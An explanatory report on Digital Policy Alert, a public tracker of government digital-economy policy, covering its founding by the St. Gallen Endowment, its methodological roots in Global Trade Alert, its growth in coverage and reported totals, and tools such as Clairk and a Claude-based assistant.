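# Digital Policy Alert: its founding by the St. Gallen Endowment and its ties to Global Trade Alert

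## From Global Trade Alert to a new foundation and a digital tracker

Digital Policy Alert (DPA) is a free public database of government decisions that affect the digital economy. It includes laws, regulations, official guidance, court rulings and enforcement actions, on subjects from data protection and content moderation to the taxation of online services and the governance of artificial intelligence. The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade (the St. Gallen Endowment), a Swiss non-profit foundation then less than five months old, launched DPA in April 2021. The foundation's original purpose was to house an older database, Global Trade Alert (GTA), in which the economist Simon Evenett and a team of researchers had recorded government measures affecting trade and investment since 2009.

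The core of the Digital Policy Alert (DPA) website is its *Activity Tracker*, a running log of policy changes as they move from proposal to adoption and enforcement. Each change has its own entry, with its current status, the date and a short account of the latest event, the body responsible, the policy area and the kind of business affected. One entry covers the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had renewed for years. The moratorium's status is "revoked" because a ministerial conference ended in March 2026 without agreement to extend it. The declaration of the New Delhi AI Impact Summit of February 2026 appears under "design and testing standards", with AI development as the economic activity.

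The DPA team calls each such change an intervention and counts it separately from the events that move it along, so a bill that goes through consultation and amendment remains one intervention, with each step added to its history. According to civictech.guide's directory entry, *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker*, users can filter the list by jurisdiction, branch of government, type of event and other criteria, and can reuse the content under an open licence. Digital Policy Alert links each record to its official source and publishes country summaries and comparative reports in addition to the raw log.

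### Global Trade Alert, 2009 to 2020

Global Trade Alert grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. In November of that year the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, promised in Washington not to resort to protectionism, and repeated the promise in London the following April. Many people doubted them and feared what Global Trade Alert's *About Us* calls "1930s-style beggar-thy-neighbour policies", by which a country tries to help its own economy at the expense of others.

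Evenett, then a professor at the University of St. Gallen, argued in a short journal note, *Global Trade Alert* (2009), that peer pressure among governments, combined with up-to-date and comprehensive information, would help to deter protectionist acts, and that this information was missing. He conceded that nobody had brought back the across-the-board tariff increases of the early 1930s. He was concerned about stimulus packages, bailouts and subsidies, many of which contained clauses that harmed foreign exporters, investors and workers. WTO agreements did not cover some of these measures, so a monitor limited to WTO rules would have missed them.

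The GTA website went live on 8 June 2009 with seven sample measures. The team would post a measure if it could document discrimination against foreign commercial interests, and would add a neutral explanation. It would not rule on whether the measure was legal under WTO law, or even whether it was "protectionist", and Evenett promised no naming and shaming. On the same day, the British government, which was helping to pay for the project, described it in less neutral terms. In the Department for International Development's *World Trade Week UK* (2009), ministers called it an "anti-protectionism watchdog" that would produce evidence of the damage done by protectionist policies and advise governments on less protectionist ways to support their economies.

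The usual one-line history of GTA is also too simple about where it began. Global Trade Alert describes a decade of growth "coordinated and housed in the University of St.Gallen". But in the documents from 2009, the coordinator is the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London-based network of economists. The British release names CEPR as the body that would run GTA, and Evenett called it a CEPR initiative that he convened. A St. Gallen institute's own page on the project, the University of St.Gallen's *Global Trade Alert*, also describes CEPR as coordinating the work under Evenett's direction. He was both a professor in St. Gallen and co-director of CEPR's trade programme, which probably explains the overlap. By 2020 the staff and activities were in St. Gallen, at the university's Swiss Institute for International Economics and Applied Economic Research.

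GTA had not started as a permanent institution either. In his 2009 note, Evenett promised the service "over the next twelve months" and left open whether this sort of online monitoring should become a lasting feature of trade policy. According to a chart in his slides *The Global Trade & Digital Policy Alerts* (2021), the total number of published interventions rose from 647 in 2009 to 30,629 in 2020, which was a lot of material for a project inside a university institute to maintain.

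### The St. Gallen Endowment

Evenett, the University of St. Gallen and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation created the St. Gallen Endowment on 25 November 2020 in Rapperswil-Jona, Switzerland. The Max Schmidheiny Foundation is a family foundation that has promoted a liberal economic and social order since 1978. The University of St. Gallen's *New Foundation created to take forward the work of the Global Trade Alert* (2020) announced the endowment the next day. Thomas Schmidheiny became chairman of the board, and the university's rector, Bernhard Ehrenzeller, became vice-chairman. Evenett and Andreas Kirchschläger took the other two seats. Johannes Fritz, an economist who had been a project leader at the St. Gallen institute, became chief executive.

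Under Swiss law, nobody may withdraw profits or surpluses from such a foundation, and it must put any income back into its stated activities. GTA's staff and activities moved to the foundation, which became GTA's institutional home on 1 January 2021.

The English announcement of GTA's separation from the university gives little explanation beyond the statement that "with this independence" GTA could widen its activity and impact. The German version, the University of St.Gallen's *Neue Stiftung gegründet, um die Forschungsarbeit des «Global Trade Alert»* (2020), gives more detail. The university expected the gain to come mainly from a broader financial base and a board with prominent members, some of them from outside the university. It added that the project's size and structure suggested separating it. The German word for "independence" here is *Selbständigkeit*, which means self-reliance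 more than freedom from influence. Together, the two versions describe a practical reorganisation of a project that had outgrown its institute. Neither suggests that the university had interfered with the research or that anyone was trying to get away from it.

The separation was only partial. In the English text, the rector spoke of a permanent fixture "within the HSG ecosystem" (HSG is the university's abbreviation), while the German text refers to a permanent research project *at* the university. The foundation's purpose clause, which the company-data site graph.swiss reproduces from the Swiss commercial register, commits it to effective cooperation with the university, partly to raise the university's standing. In June 2022, the University of St.Gallen's press office still described both GTA and DPA as belonging to the university in *29. Global Trade Alert* (2022), but explained a few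 paragraphs later that GTA had been part of the foundation since 2021.

The register's earliest listed entry for the foundation is dated 30 November 2020, five days after the ceremony, which is an ordinary gap between founding and registration. When the business school IMD announced a partnership in 2024, it listed Thomas Schmidheiny himself among the founders instead of the family foundation. The university's announcement and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation's *Partnerships* page both name the family foundation, so IMD's wording looks like shorthand.

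Neither version of the November 2020 announcement, which is about GTA, mentions digital policy. The foundation's purpose clause, in its current wording, does not single out digital rules either, but it is broad enough to include them. It covers government decisions affecting any form of domestic or cross-border commerce, including whatever that commerce needs as an input or precondition, and it allows the programme to change as the trading system does. The foundation could therefore add a second database without changing its purpose.

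### The launch of Digital Policy Alert

The first public sign of the new project was an academic paper, *Mapping Policies Affecting Digital Trade* (2021), which Evenett and Fritz presented on 1 and 2 March that year at an online-trade conference organised by the University of Sussex. Both gave the St. Gallen Endowment as an affiliation. They argued that governments were regulating the digital economy without a comprehensive account of one another's rules that would allow comparison, and they sketched how somebody might build one. Nobody had done so, they explained, because collecting the data is slow and costly, researchers gain little by it, and officials at international organisations have reason to prefer quicker results. The Endowment, a newly founded charity whose staff already collected policy data professionally, was an obvious candidate for the job.

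The activity tracker launched publicly six weeks later, on 15 April 2021, according to Evenett's slides from a talk on 26 November 2021. It covered the G20 and the member states of the European Union. The slides also list a second product, a detailed mapping that would break laws into comparable parts, as due in the first quarter of 2022. DPA therefore began with one of its two planned products, the one closer to the work GTA's staff already did.

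Other sources give dates that seem to conflict with April 2021, though most of them measure something else:

| Source | Date or period given | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evenett's slides | 15 April 2021 | Public launch of the activity tracker |
| DPA's own description | 2021 | Establishment of DPA |
| World Economic Forum article, December 2021 | "six months of operation" | Period covered by the first findings |
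| DPA presentation, July 2025 | 2020 | Earliest government actions on record |

The last row comes from *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert* (Giardini 2025), slides by DPA's associate director, Tommaso Giardini. From early on, the database held records older than itself. In December 2021 Fritz reported around 1,000 tracked changes, about 700 of them from that year, so the team must have added some earlier changes retrospectively. The "six months" is harder to reconcile with mid-April. It may be a round figure, or the period analysed by the time writing began. The exact date in Evenett's slides agrees with Fritz's account and with the DSI's *The Digital Policy Alert*, a University of Zurich page that also gives April 2021. There is no good reason to prefer another date.

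Evenett introduced the project to an Asian audience on 16 June 2021, two months in, at a webinar hosted by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. In its announcement, RSIS attributed the work to the GTA team and described GTA as "being extended to cover digital trade". By the end of the year, Fritz was presenting DPA under its own name, as a new initiative of the foundation alongside GTA.

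He did so in December at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. According to the live captions of IGF's *Mapping and measuring digital trade restrictions* (2021), Fritz said that DPA was a response to the large amount of policy governments were making that affected the digital economy. No publicly accessible inventory tracked all of it in good time, and he said there was a worry that the internet might fragment as a result.

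As examples, Fritz said that Chinese shipping data was no longer reaching the rest of the world, so people did not know where their goods were, and that some merchants overseas were wary of dealing with Europeans because they feared liability under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. More broadly, he thought that if every market has its own rules, complying with them makes entry expensive, and consumers in small or poor markets are the most likely to go without. The activity tracker was meant to alert people while a rule was still a draft, so that firms and groups without a policy department could give their views before it was adopted. The detailed mapping would then let users see where national laws actually differed.

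The second observation is more open to dispute. Fritz shared the session with three other projects gathering data on digital trade policy, and his own March paper had reviewed earlier collections by the OECD and the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank. The claim is defensible only with all its qualifiers: public, timely, and covering the whole range of digital policy, not just trade restrictions.

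The worry is harder to test, and the first findings did not settle it. *How to improve digital economy regulation through increased transparency*, published by the World Economic Forum that December, reported that fewer than 50 of the more than 700 changes recorded for 2021 openly discriminated against foreign digital suppliers. It argued that open discrimination is a poor guide in this field, because a government can easily claim to treat all large platforms alike when none of them is domestic. That is reasonable, but it means the case for DPA at its launch rested on an argument about hidden effects, with rather little support from the count. GTA had started similarly in 2009, with a fear about where policy was heading and a plan to collect the evidence.

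### Who founded it

The St. Gallen Endowment founded DPA, and Evenett and Fritz were the people responsible. Biographical profiles often credit Evenett alone. The World Economic Forum's *Simon Evenett* describes him as the founder of both databases and does not mention Fritz. Other profiles are more careful. The St. Gallen Symposium's *Prof. Simon Evenett* credits him with co-founding the Endowment, which "hosts" DPA, but does not say who started the database.

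Documents from 2021 suggest that Evenett and Fritz created the Digital Policy Alert. They wrote the March paper together, and a World Economic Forum article contains the words "we created the Digital Policy Alert". The Forum's page has no byline, but a repost on the site eTrade for all credits the article to both of them. Fritz also used "we" at the IGF. The word could include the wider team, however, and DPA's own description lists no individual founder, only the Endowment as the parent organisation and Fritz as managing director.

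Evenett's sole credit for DPA probably comes from confusing its founding with those of GTA and the Endowment. He started GTA and was the only individual among the Endowment's three founders, which makes it easy to credit him with everything the Endowment later built. The joint claim that he and Fritz made within months of the launch is better evidence than a later one-paragraph biography. The university and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation helped found the organisation that runs DPA, but nothing in the launch documents indicates that either helped create the database.

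## How the trade-monitoring method was adapted to digital rules

When Evenett and Fritz turned to digital rules, GTA's team had already spent more than a decade finding, checking and sorting government measures. DPA kept much of that routine but dropped GTA's central judgement of whether a measure favours local firms over foreign ones.

### How Global Trade Alert records a measure

Global Trade Alert analysts regularly check a library of government websites and official gazettes for leads for new entries, increasingly with software that detects changes. They also get leads from newspapers, industry associations and law firms. They then look for an official document that confirms each lead, and by late 2018 they had found one for more than 93% of entries. The database covers only actions that governments have taken on their own since November 2008, so it excludes trade agreements.

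The analyst then applies the Relative Treatment Test, judging whether the measure, once in effect, improves, worsens or leaves unchanged the position of local firms relative to their direct foreign rivals. A higher tariff on imported steel helps local steelmakers against foreign ones. So does a subsidy that only local steelmakers can claim, even though it isn't applied at the border, because the test doesn't depend on a measure's legal form. GTA excludes health, safety and technical standards unless there is clear evidence that a government used them to distort the market.

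The analyst then records the type of measure, the products or sectors concerned, the relevant dates and the level of government, and assigns a colour to mark the verdict. GTA uses trade statistics to identify the countries affected, leaving out those with less than $1 million of trade at stake. GTA includes discriminatory subsidies only if they exceed $10 million. Two senior team members review the draft, and GTA publishes it only if both approve.

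No government has a say in this. The WTO, by contrast, asks its members to verify information about their own economies before it publishes its monitoring reports, although it also uses GTA as a source.

The method's count of protectionist actions drew criticism almost at once. In *The myth of rising protectionism*, published in October 2009, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik criticized GTA's figure of 192 such actions since the previous November. He argued that few of them were more than a nuisance. The most common were side effects of bailouts, often unintended, and the financial industry was the sector most often affected. GTA also had no figures from before the crisis, so there was no way to tell whether 192 was high.

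Later work with GTA data answers part of this, although GTA still has no data from before the crisis. A 2018 policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative found that G20 protectionism had not faded after the initial shock of the crisis and that member governments were still adding 200 to 250 distortions every quarter. GTA's team also began to examine how much trade the measures affected. In *Going It Alone*, Evenett and Fritz (2019) found that the trade discrimination of the populist years had not spread to a larger share of world trade. This somewhat supports Rodrik's point that a count alone can mislead.

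### The plan of March 2021

In their March 2021 paper, Evenett and Fritz began with three existing collections of digital trade policies. One was the OECD's index of restrictions on digital services, which drew on 37 types of policy in 46 jurisdictions. They found 143 interventions since 2010 underlying its scores. Some entries had no implementation date. The only entry for Canada was an undated rule on domain names that had taken effect in 2000.

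The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE) had built a much larger database, the Digital Trade Estimates, which covered over 1,700 interventions in 64 jurisdictions by December 2017. As far as Evenett and Fritz could tell, ECIPE had stopped monitoring. The third source was the US trade office's annual report on foreign trade barriers. The editions from 2015 to 2020 contained 116 digital entries involving 40 governments. These entries largely reflect complaints from influential American companies, and they leave out the United States' own measures.

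Rules on data were the most common type in all three collections, which had little else in common. Foreign investment and access to online content took up a larger share of the American reports than of ECIPE's database, while competition law was more prominent in the OECD's. At the IGF session in December 2021, Martina Ferracane of the European University Institute pointed out that ECIPE had found many measures in France and Germany, whereas the OECD had found more in eastern Europe. Some of the difference must come from scope, since the OECD index covers only services.

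Evenett and Fritz put much of the blame on a design the three collectors shared, which they called form-based monitoring. Each collector recorded policies that fit a fixed list of types. Such a list is likely to miss new kinds of rule, and a government that wants to protect local firms can deliberately choose a type of policy that isn't on it. They acknowledged that this applies less to the American reports, because companies can complain to the US government about anything. Totals also depend on what is on the list. In November 2017 the WTO stopped counting anti-dumping and similar duties as trade restrictions in its G20 report. The total for 2012 to 2016 was 382, but it would have been 1,591 with those duties included.

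Their alternative was attribute-based monitoring, which sorts policies by their properties, whatever their legal form. GTA's Relative Treatment Test examines one such property. For digital policy they proposed four:

- **Even-handedness:** whether a policy treats domestic firms and comparable foreign firms alike.
- **Transparency:** whether officials apply it openly enough for companies to know where they stand.
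- **Best practice:** whether its design and enforcement conform to international norms.
- **Engagement:** whether foreign firms and governments can comment on drafts on the same terms as local businesses.

To limit the room for opinion, analysts would replace each judgement with something they could check. For example, they would look for a statement in a law's text that it follows a recognised standard, rather than decide for themselves whether the law was "best practice". For the enforcement of competition law, they could use the published principles of the International Competition Network, a group of national authorities, to check, one by one, whether an agency gives timely notice, discloses its evidence and explains its findings.

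This makes the classification more consistent, but the choice of attributes still reflects a point of view. Evenett and Fritz drew the four from position papers by people seeking to influence policy, and they noted that the demand for engagement came largely from American commentary. All four are things a foreign company would want to know. How well a law protects users counts only if an international standard covers it. The attributes therefore suit a trade ministry, the user Evenett and Fritz had most in mind, better than a consumer group.

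Evenett and Fritz also saw two ways in which digital rules differ from the tariffs and subsidies that GTA was used to. First, the lack of a data protection or copyright law can shape a digital market, so a complete map has to show which laws are missing, whereas GTA does not need to record tariffs that nobody imposed. Second, digital rules can have what they called "directional ambiguity". Hardly anyone disputes that a higher tariff disadvantages foreign suppliers, but the effect of a new privacy right on foreign firms is much less obvious. They accepted that analysts would sometimes be unable to say whether relative treatment had changed.

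For each policy, analysts would answer six questions: what, where, when, why, who, and how reliable the information is. These questions break down into more than 30 items.

### South Korea's app-store law as a worked example

South Korea's 2021 law on app-store payments is a good test of the questions. App stores could take a commission of up to 30% on in-app purchases. According to JURIST's *South Korea legislative committee approves bill banning Big Tech commission dominance* (2021), the bill came after Google announced a new requirement for all app developers in September 2020, and was meant to stop app stores from using their market dominance to force particular payment systems on developers. The Drum's *South Korea moves to regulate Google and Apple’s control of app-store payments* (2021) adds that the bill also banned stores from unreasonably delaying or deleting apps, with fines of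 up to 3% of a company's South Korean revenue.

The table sets the answers beside the entry in DPA's database, Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

| Question | The law | What DPA's entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| What? | App stores may not force developers to use the store's own payment system | Title, description, policy area (competition), policy instrument, business affected (app stores) |
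| Where? | South Korea, with American companies most exposed | South Korea, with no field for affected countries |
| When? | Passed by committee on 25 August 2021, adopted on 31 August, in force on 14 September | All three dates |
| Why? | To stop dominant stores from abusing their position | No field for purpose |
| Who? | The National Assembly, with a regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, issuing the detailed rules | Branch, body and level of government |
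| How reliable? | Official documents exist for each step | A source link for each event, with no rating |

Most of this is routine. The difficulty starts with the Relative Treatment Test, because the answer depends on which firms one compares.

The app-store ban applies to operators of app markets whatever their nationality, so an analyst who goes by the wording would record no change in the relative treatment of foreign firms. But the law's intended targets were widely known. Cha's *The World's First Korean In-App Payment Regulation* gives its popular name as the "Google Gapjil Prevention Act", *gapjil* being the Korean word for bullying by someone in a stronger position. An analyst who goes by the practical effect might therefore call the ban harmful to foreign firms.

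The answer differs again for developers. Korean app companies could avoid the commission when customers chose another way to pay, as Sohn (2021) explained in *App Developers' Payments Dilemma*, but a foreign developer selling to Korean users could presumably do the same. Rival payment services, which may be Korean or foreign, also get a chance to compete. *Korea Adopts Balanced Regulation for In-App Billing* (2022), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, welcomed the law as good practice and pointed to possible new revenue for operators.

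One law can thus be classified as neutral, harmful or liberalising. The March paper would classify it by its formal wording, as "neutral". Different analysts can apply that rule in the same way, but it relies on the kind of formal equality that Evenett and Fritz, writing for the World Economic Forum nine months later, called a poor guide to digital policy.

The case also shows why a missing law matters. Before the amendment, the stores largely set their own payment terms. Google's announcement mattered a great deal to Korean developers, but a database of government acts would not have recorded it because it was a company's decision.

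### What the database kept and what it left out

Evenett and Fritz distinguished between the flow of new policy and the stock of existing policy, and DPA's two products roughly follow that division. The activity tracker covers new policy. The detailed mapping is better suited to existing policy and to gaps in the law, like the one South Korea filled, because a tracker that logs events can't record the absence of a law.

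DPA's procedure is close to GTA's. The team works from official sources and, according to Giardini, reviews each item in two steps. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) describes a workflow that combines people and software, and a two-part classification covering the authorities involved and the substance of the change.

DPA covers a much wider range of items than GTA because it selects them by subject and does not require a change in relative treatment. Its activity tracker includes an investigation that 44 US state attorneys general announced in August 2025 into what technology companies were doing to stop the spread of non-consensual intimate images. It also includes the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence of April 2025. Neither seems likely to pass GTA's test. Users can filter the tracker to show only binding rules.

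Of the four attributes in the March paper, engagement is the most clearly visible in DPA's work. DPA follows policies from the draft stage and lists the closing dates of consultations among its upcoming events, such as 30 November 2026 for a Bank of Ghana draft directive on credit risk. A foreign company can learn from this list when to comment, but not whether the authorities will treat its comments like those of a local firm.

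The assessment of even-handedness has carried over less well. Users of Global Trade Alert's *Data Center* can filter measures by the countries affected, GTA's evaluation, the type of commerce affected and a United Nations classification of trade measures. The March paper proposed recording similar information for digital policies where feasible. DPA's entry on the Korean law has no fields for this information or for whether a law follows an international standard. The entry also doesn't assess whether the law discriminates against foreign suppliers, though the team can evidently make such assessments, since it reported in December 2021 how many of that year's changes openly discriminated against them.

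Uncertainty about the direction of a rule's effect is a plausible reason for leaving out the verdict and the affected countries, because in cases like South Korea's both would often be guesses. It does not explain why there is no field for purpose, since governments usually state their reasons and an analyst could copy them down.

DPA's classification is also more form-based than the paper suggests. Analysts assign each change to a policy area and an instrument from a prepared list, and in February 2025 Fritz and Giardini had to add a new instrument, government access to data. This is less of a weakness than it was in the older inventories, provided that analysts use the list only to label changes and not to choose which ones to include.

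Rodrik's objection to counting applies with more force to DPA than it did to GTA. DPA has one entry for the Korean law and another, *Amended enforcement decree for the Telecommunications Business Act*, for the detailed rules the regulator adopted that November. One policy therefore counts as two interventions, partly because of how Korean law works. Evenett and Fritz warned in their paper that a single broad law may matter more than a series of narrow ones. GTA could respond by weighting measures by the trade they affect. But the same paper noted that there were no widely accepted annual figures for digital trade, and many of the rules in DPA are not about trade. A high count for a country therefore shows little more than that its authorities are active.

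### Was it the first?

Digital Policy Alert calls itself "the world's first public and independent repository of policy changes affecting the digital economy". Whether that is true depends on what "public", "independent" and "policy changes" mean.

If "independent" means separate from governments, it excludes two of the inventories in the March paper, because the OECD is an intergovernmental organisation and the US trade office is part of a government. ECIPE's database is a more serious rival to DPA because a think tank produced it, it was open to the public, and it existed at least three years before DPA. At the IGF session, Ferracane called it the first initiative of its kind and said that academics and international organisations were still using it, even though ECIPE had discontinued it.

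The three projects presented beside DPA that day do less damage to the claim:

- The UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific already had public data and an index of digital trade rules, but it is an intergovernmental body and covers one region.
- The UN's commission for Africa had started its project towards the end of 2020 and was still gathering data on 28 countries.
- The European University Institute's project, which Ferracane managed, began in July 2021, three months after DPA's launch, and planned to finish collecting data the following March.

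All three were building indices, which score countries on how restrictive or open they are. Ferracane noted that DPA was not building one. This was consistent with the March paper, which suggested that some earlier projects had rushed to produce numbers before asking what the information was for. Fritz told the session he hoped DPA's data would fit into the others' work.

Other organisations also tracked digital policy. The Council on Economic Policies' June 2021 webinar, *Digital Trade Policies*, compared GTA's data on digital trade measures with data from the OECD and ECIPE and a mapping of data governance from George Washington University. Digital Watch, an observatory run by DiploFoundation as part of a Swiss government initiative, provides a running summary of digital policy and a calendar of consultations. Its official backing makes it less independent in DPA's sense, but like DPA it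 alerts people to upcoming policy changes.

DPA's claim to be the "first public and independent repository" holds up only because it specifies "policy changes". ECIPE had already collected restrictions on digital trade for an index, but it stopped, and none of the earlier inventories logged changes across all of digital policy as they happened. "First continuously updated public log of digital policy changes from an independent body" would be a fair description. Without the emphasis on change, DPA's claim gives ECIPE too little credit. The claim on the DSI page that there is "currently no international monitoring effort" for laws affecting the digital economy is broader still, yet the OECD had been collecting such rules since 2014.

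## How coverage grew beyond the G20

By the end of 2021, DPA held about 1,000 records from the G20 countries, the members of the European Union and Switzerland. Evenett and Fritz wrote in their World Economic Forum article that it followed nine areas of law. In April 2022, Fritz (2022) gave the number as 11 in *The state of digital trade barriers and internet fragmentation*. DPA now advertises more than a dozen.

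The tracker focused on its original list of countries but was never strictly limited to it. *Emergent Digital Fragmentation* (Evenett and Fritz, 2022) reported that those countries accounted for 92% of entries in June 2022. The rest came from places the team did not follow systematically. Systematic coverage of other regions came later. In February 2025, Fritz and Giardini updated the tracker's handbook to add eight African countries: Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Rwanda. Giardini's July 2025 slides also list six members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

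DPA now advertises coverage of "50+ jurisdictions", which fits these lists. The G20's 19 countries, the other 24 EU members and Switzerland make 44. The additions bring the total to 57 or 58, depending on whether the six ASEAN countries include Indonesia, which is already counted as a G20 member. In May 2026, however, the Digital Policy Alert tracker page still described its scope as the G20, the EU and Switzerland, more than a year after DPA added the African countries.

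Large gaps remain. All the announced additions are in Africa and Southeast Asia, so in Latin America DPA appears to systematically track only the three G20 members, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Most African countries are still not on the list.

In March 2025, the charts on the Digital Policy Alert website still went back only to 1 January 2020. Argentina passed its general data protection law in 2000, Russia in 2006 and Mexico in 2010, so the record can include only later changes to these laws. Evenett and Fritz acknowledged in 2022 that their historical coverage was too limited to compare such older laws in detail.

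### What the totals count

DPA reported over 10,000 interventions in July 2025. Its early 2026 total of over 23,000 almost certainly counts events, of which one intervention can have several, so the database did not more than double between those dates.

| Date | Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | about 1,000 | policy changes |
| June 2022 | 1,731 | interventions, with 2,999 events |
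| 2023 | over 3,800 | policy changes |
| July 2025 | over 10,000 | interventions |
| Early 2026 | over 23,000 | described as interventions, but almost certainly events |
| April 2026 | 12,806 | policy changes, with 23,243 events |
| May 2026 | over 16,000 | described as policy changes, but hard to reconcile with the April figure |

The 23,000 figure comes from an email to subscribers, in which Digital Policy Alert (2026) described its database as holding "23,000+ digital policy interventions". The civictech.guide directory entry, last modified on 30 April 2026, lists 23,243 events and 12,806 policy changes. That is about 1.8 events per change, close to the 1.7 of June 2022. Fritz and Giardini also treat interventions and events as separate units in the handbook, so the email's wording looks like a mistake rather than a new definition.

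The figure of 16,000 is harder to explain. Digital Policy Alert describes its coverage on one page as "over 16,000 policy changes documented since 2021". If "since 2021" excludes measures from 2020, the total should be lower than 12,806. The figure may be an old count of events with the wrong label, but that is a guess.

The database grew from 1,731 interventions in June 2022 to 12,806 in April 2026, or by about 240 a month. Between July 2025 and April 2026, it grew by at most 28%. Neither figure measures how fast governments are regulating, because the team was also adding countries and recording measures it had missed.

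Fritz tried to check how much DPA was missing by comparing it with the US trade office's 2022 report on foreign trade barriers. He limited both to measures that the G20, EU members and Switzerland had adopted or implemented since January 2021. The US report had 64 digital trade barriers and DPA had 258. Fifty of DPA's were US measures, which the report leaves out, so the fairer comparison is 208 to 64.

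That is still a wide margin, but it depends on what Fritz meant by a barrier. He and Evenett had counted few openly discriminatory changes for 2021, so most of the 258 must be rules that apply to everyone but might make foreign business harder, such as data protection laws. The comparison is decent evidence that DPA covers more than the American report, but weaker evidence that DPA misses little, because the DPA team cross-checked its database against the American list for the article.

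### The joint report of June 2022

*Emergent Digital Fragmentation*, published on 28 June 2022, was GTA's 29th report and the first to use both databases. Evenett and Fritz argued that policymakers were "flying blind" because no official body had a worldwide mandate to track digital policy and the last broad inventory, ECIPE's, was four years old.

Neither database could fill that gap alone. DPA covered regulation of matters such as personal data and online content only from 2020, and GTA's records, which went back to 2008, included little of it.

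To join them, Evenett and Fritz defined the digital economy as a whole supply chain, from mining lithium and rare earths, through semiconductors, hardware and software, to online platforms and the delivery of digital services. On this definition, an export ban on a mineral and a duty to delete users' data both count as digital policy. The GTA team selected records with nine overlapping lists of products, sectors and measures. Nearly 2,900 of the records matched only a list of sectors that the team had drawn up itself, so the total depends a good deal on the team's choice of sectors.

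The report's "over 15,000" acts break down as follows:

| Database | Type of act | Number |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | Laws, regulations and enforcement since 2020 | 1,731 |
| GTA | Subsidies | 8,354 |
| GTA | Other measures that discriminate against foreign firms | 2,517 |
| GTA | Measures that liberalise trade or investment | about 2,600 |

GTA therefore supplied almost nine-tenths of the evidence. The University of St.Gallen's *29th Global Trade Alert* (2022) splits the total differently, into 3,000 regulatory records and over 12,000 commercial ones. The figure of 3,000 matches DPA's count of events, so the university seems to have mixed the two units. The 15,000 may also include some double counting, since a minority of GTA's 61 types of measure overlap with DPA's.

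More than half the acts, 8,354 in all, are subsidies, which is awkward for a report about digital fragmentation, the splitting of the digital economy along national or regional lines. In their summary of *The perils of unilateralism*, Evenett and Fritz conceded that subsidies do not, strictly speaking, fragment markets. They argued that governments tend to use subsidies and trade barriers as substitutes, and would turn to barriers once they had to repair their finances after the pandemic. That is a forecast about later policy, and the subsidies themselves are not evidence of fragmentation.

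The report's most useful finding on trade is that a third of world trade in digital goods faced barriers to market access. Because this figure is a share of trade, it avoids some of the problems of counting measures that differ greatly in importance.

Evenett and Fritz also found about twice as much discrimination in digital sectors as in goods trade overall. At the end of 2019, 5,857 harmful measures and 1,576 liberalising ones were in force in digital sectors, a ratio of 3.7 to 1, compared with 1.7 to 1 across GTA. They described the 5,857 as excluding subsidies, but it must include them if the whole dataset had only 2,517 harmful non-subsidy measures, as they wrote elsewhere in the report. The comparison is fair only if the 1.7 to 1 ratio also includes subsidies.

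DPA's part of the report covered regulation. The number of new measures per quarter rose from 71 at the start of 2020 to 217 at the start of 2022, which Evenett and Fritz called "regulatory overdrive". Data governance had the most measures, at 632. About 55% of measures were in force and about 42% were still proposals.

Some of that acceleration may come from how the team collected the data. DPA did not exist in early 2020, so its staff had to find the 71 measures afterwards, but they could track the 217 as they appeared. Evenett and Fritz said they were still filling gaps and expected the totals to rise. The threefold increase is probably too large to be only an artefact of data collection, but its exact size is unreliable.

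They also recognized that a count of regulations cannot show whether a market is splitting, because every country might adopt the same rules. To look for divergence, they compared about a dozen recent data protection laws and drafts, including five from American states, against 28 kinds of requirement that a law might place on companies collecting personal data.

The EU's GDPR contained 23 of the 28 requirements. The laws of Brazil, China and California shared roughly three in four requirements with it. India's draft shared three in five, and Connecticut's law shared fewer. Nearly all of them gave people the right to see their data and have it deleted. They differed mostly in what companies had to do internally.

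This is much better evidence about fragmentation than the totals, and it gives a less alarming picture of one of the most disputed areas of digital policy. A company that already complies with the GDPR has less left to do in most other markets than a company from those markets has to do in the EU. But the method records only whether a requirement exists, so the Chinese and European laws can look alike on this measure and still differ greatly in strictness and enforcement.

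The report is the clearest case of the two trackers working together, though their databases remained separate. Evenett and Fritz analysed the DPA and GTA records in separate chapters, over different periods, and only the GTA records included a judgement on whether measures were discriminatory. The trackers addressed the same question and shared two lead authors and a foundation. Evenett and Fritz ended the report by recommending completing the e-commerce agreement under discussion at the WTO and putting more digital rules into regional trade deals.

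### Artificial intelligence enters the record

AI was a minor subject for DPA in 2022. Evenett and Fritz left governments' AI strategies out of the joint report because they wanted to record government actions rather than stated plans. No AI-specific instrument was among the ten most common in the database. Data protection regulation came first with 192 entries, followed by content moderation with 101.

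There was still little binding AI law to record. In April 2022 Fritz noted European and North American governments had signalled that they wanted to agree on what "trustworthy" AI meant, while Chinese regulators were taking their first concrete steps. He used both as examples of why a tracker should follow statements of intent and drafts as well as adopted laws.

By 2026, AI governance was the first subject listed on Digital Policy Alert's page of available data. The heading covers rules, regulatory guidance and international cooperation, so a count of its entries would include more than AI laws. In May 2026, for example, the tracker logged revised draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, on privacy in systems built on large language models. Such guidelines can shape later law.

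### Digests, legal texts and an AI assistant

As the log grew, the team built other ways to use it, including a series of Digital Digests that summarise digital policy in individual G20 countries. Readers can use them to learn about Brazil's or Japan's policies without piecing the information together from hundreds of entries.

Clairk, a separate tool, lets users search the current text of a law, compare it with earlier versions through coloured highlighting, and see related guidance and enforcement cases. Digital Policy Alert also tags the main obligations so that users can compare them across countries, which is close to the detailed mapping that Evenett had promised for early 2022. Clairk covers the G20, Europe and Southeast Asia, but its description does not mention the African countries that the tracker added in 2025.

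In early 2026 DPA also connected its database to Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. When a user asks a question, Claude searches the database and writes an answer with links to official documents. As a demonstration, the DPA team asked Claude for a one-page infographic on recent AI regulation around the world, with three examples.

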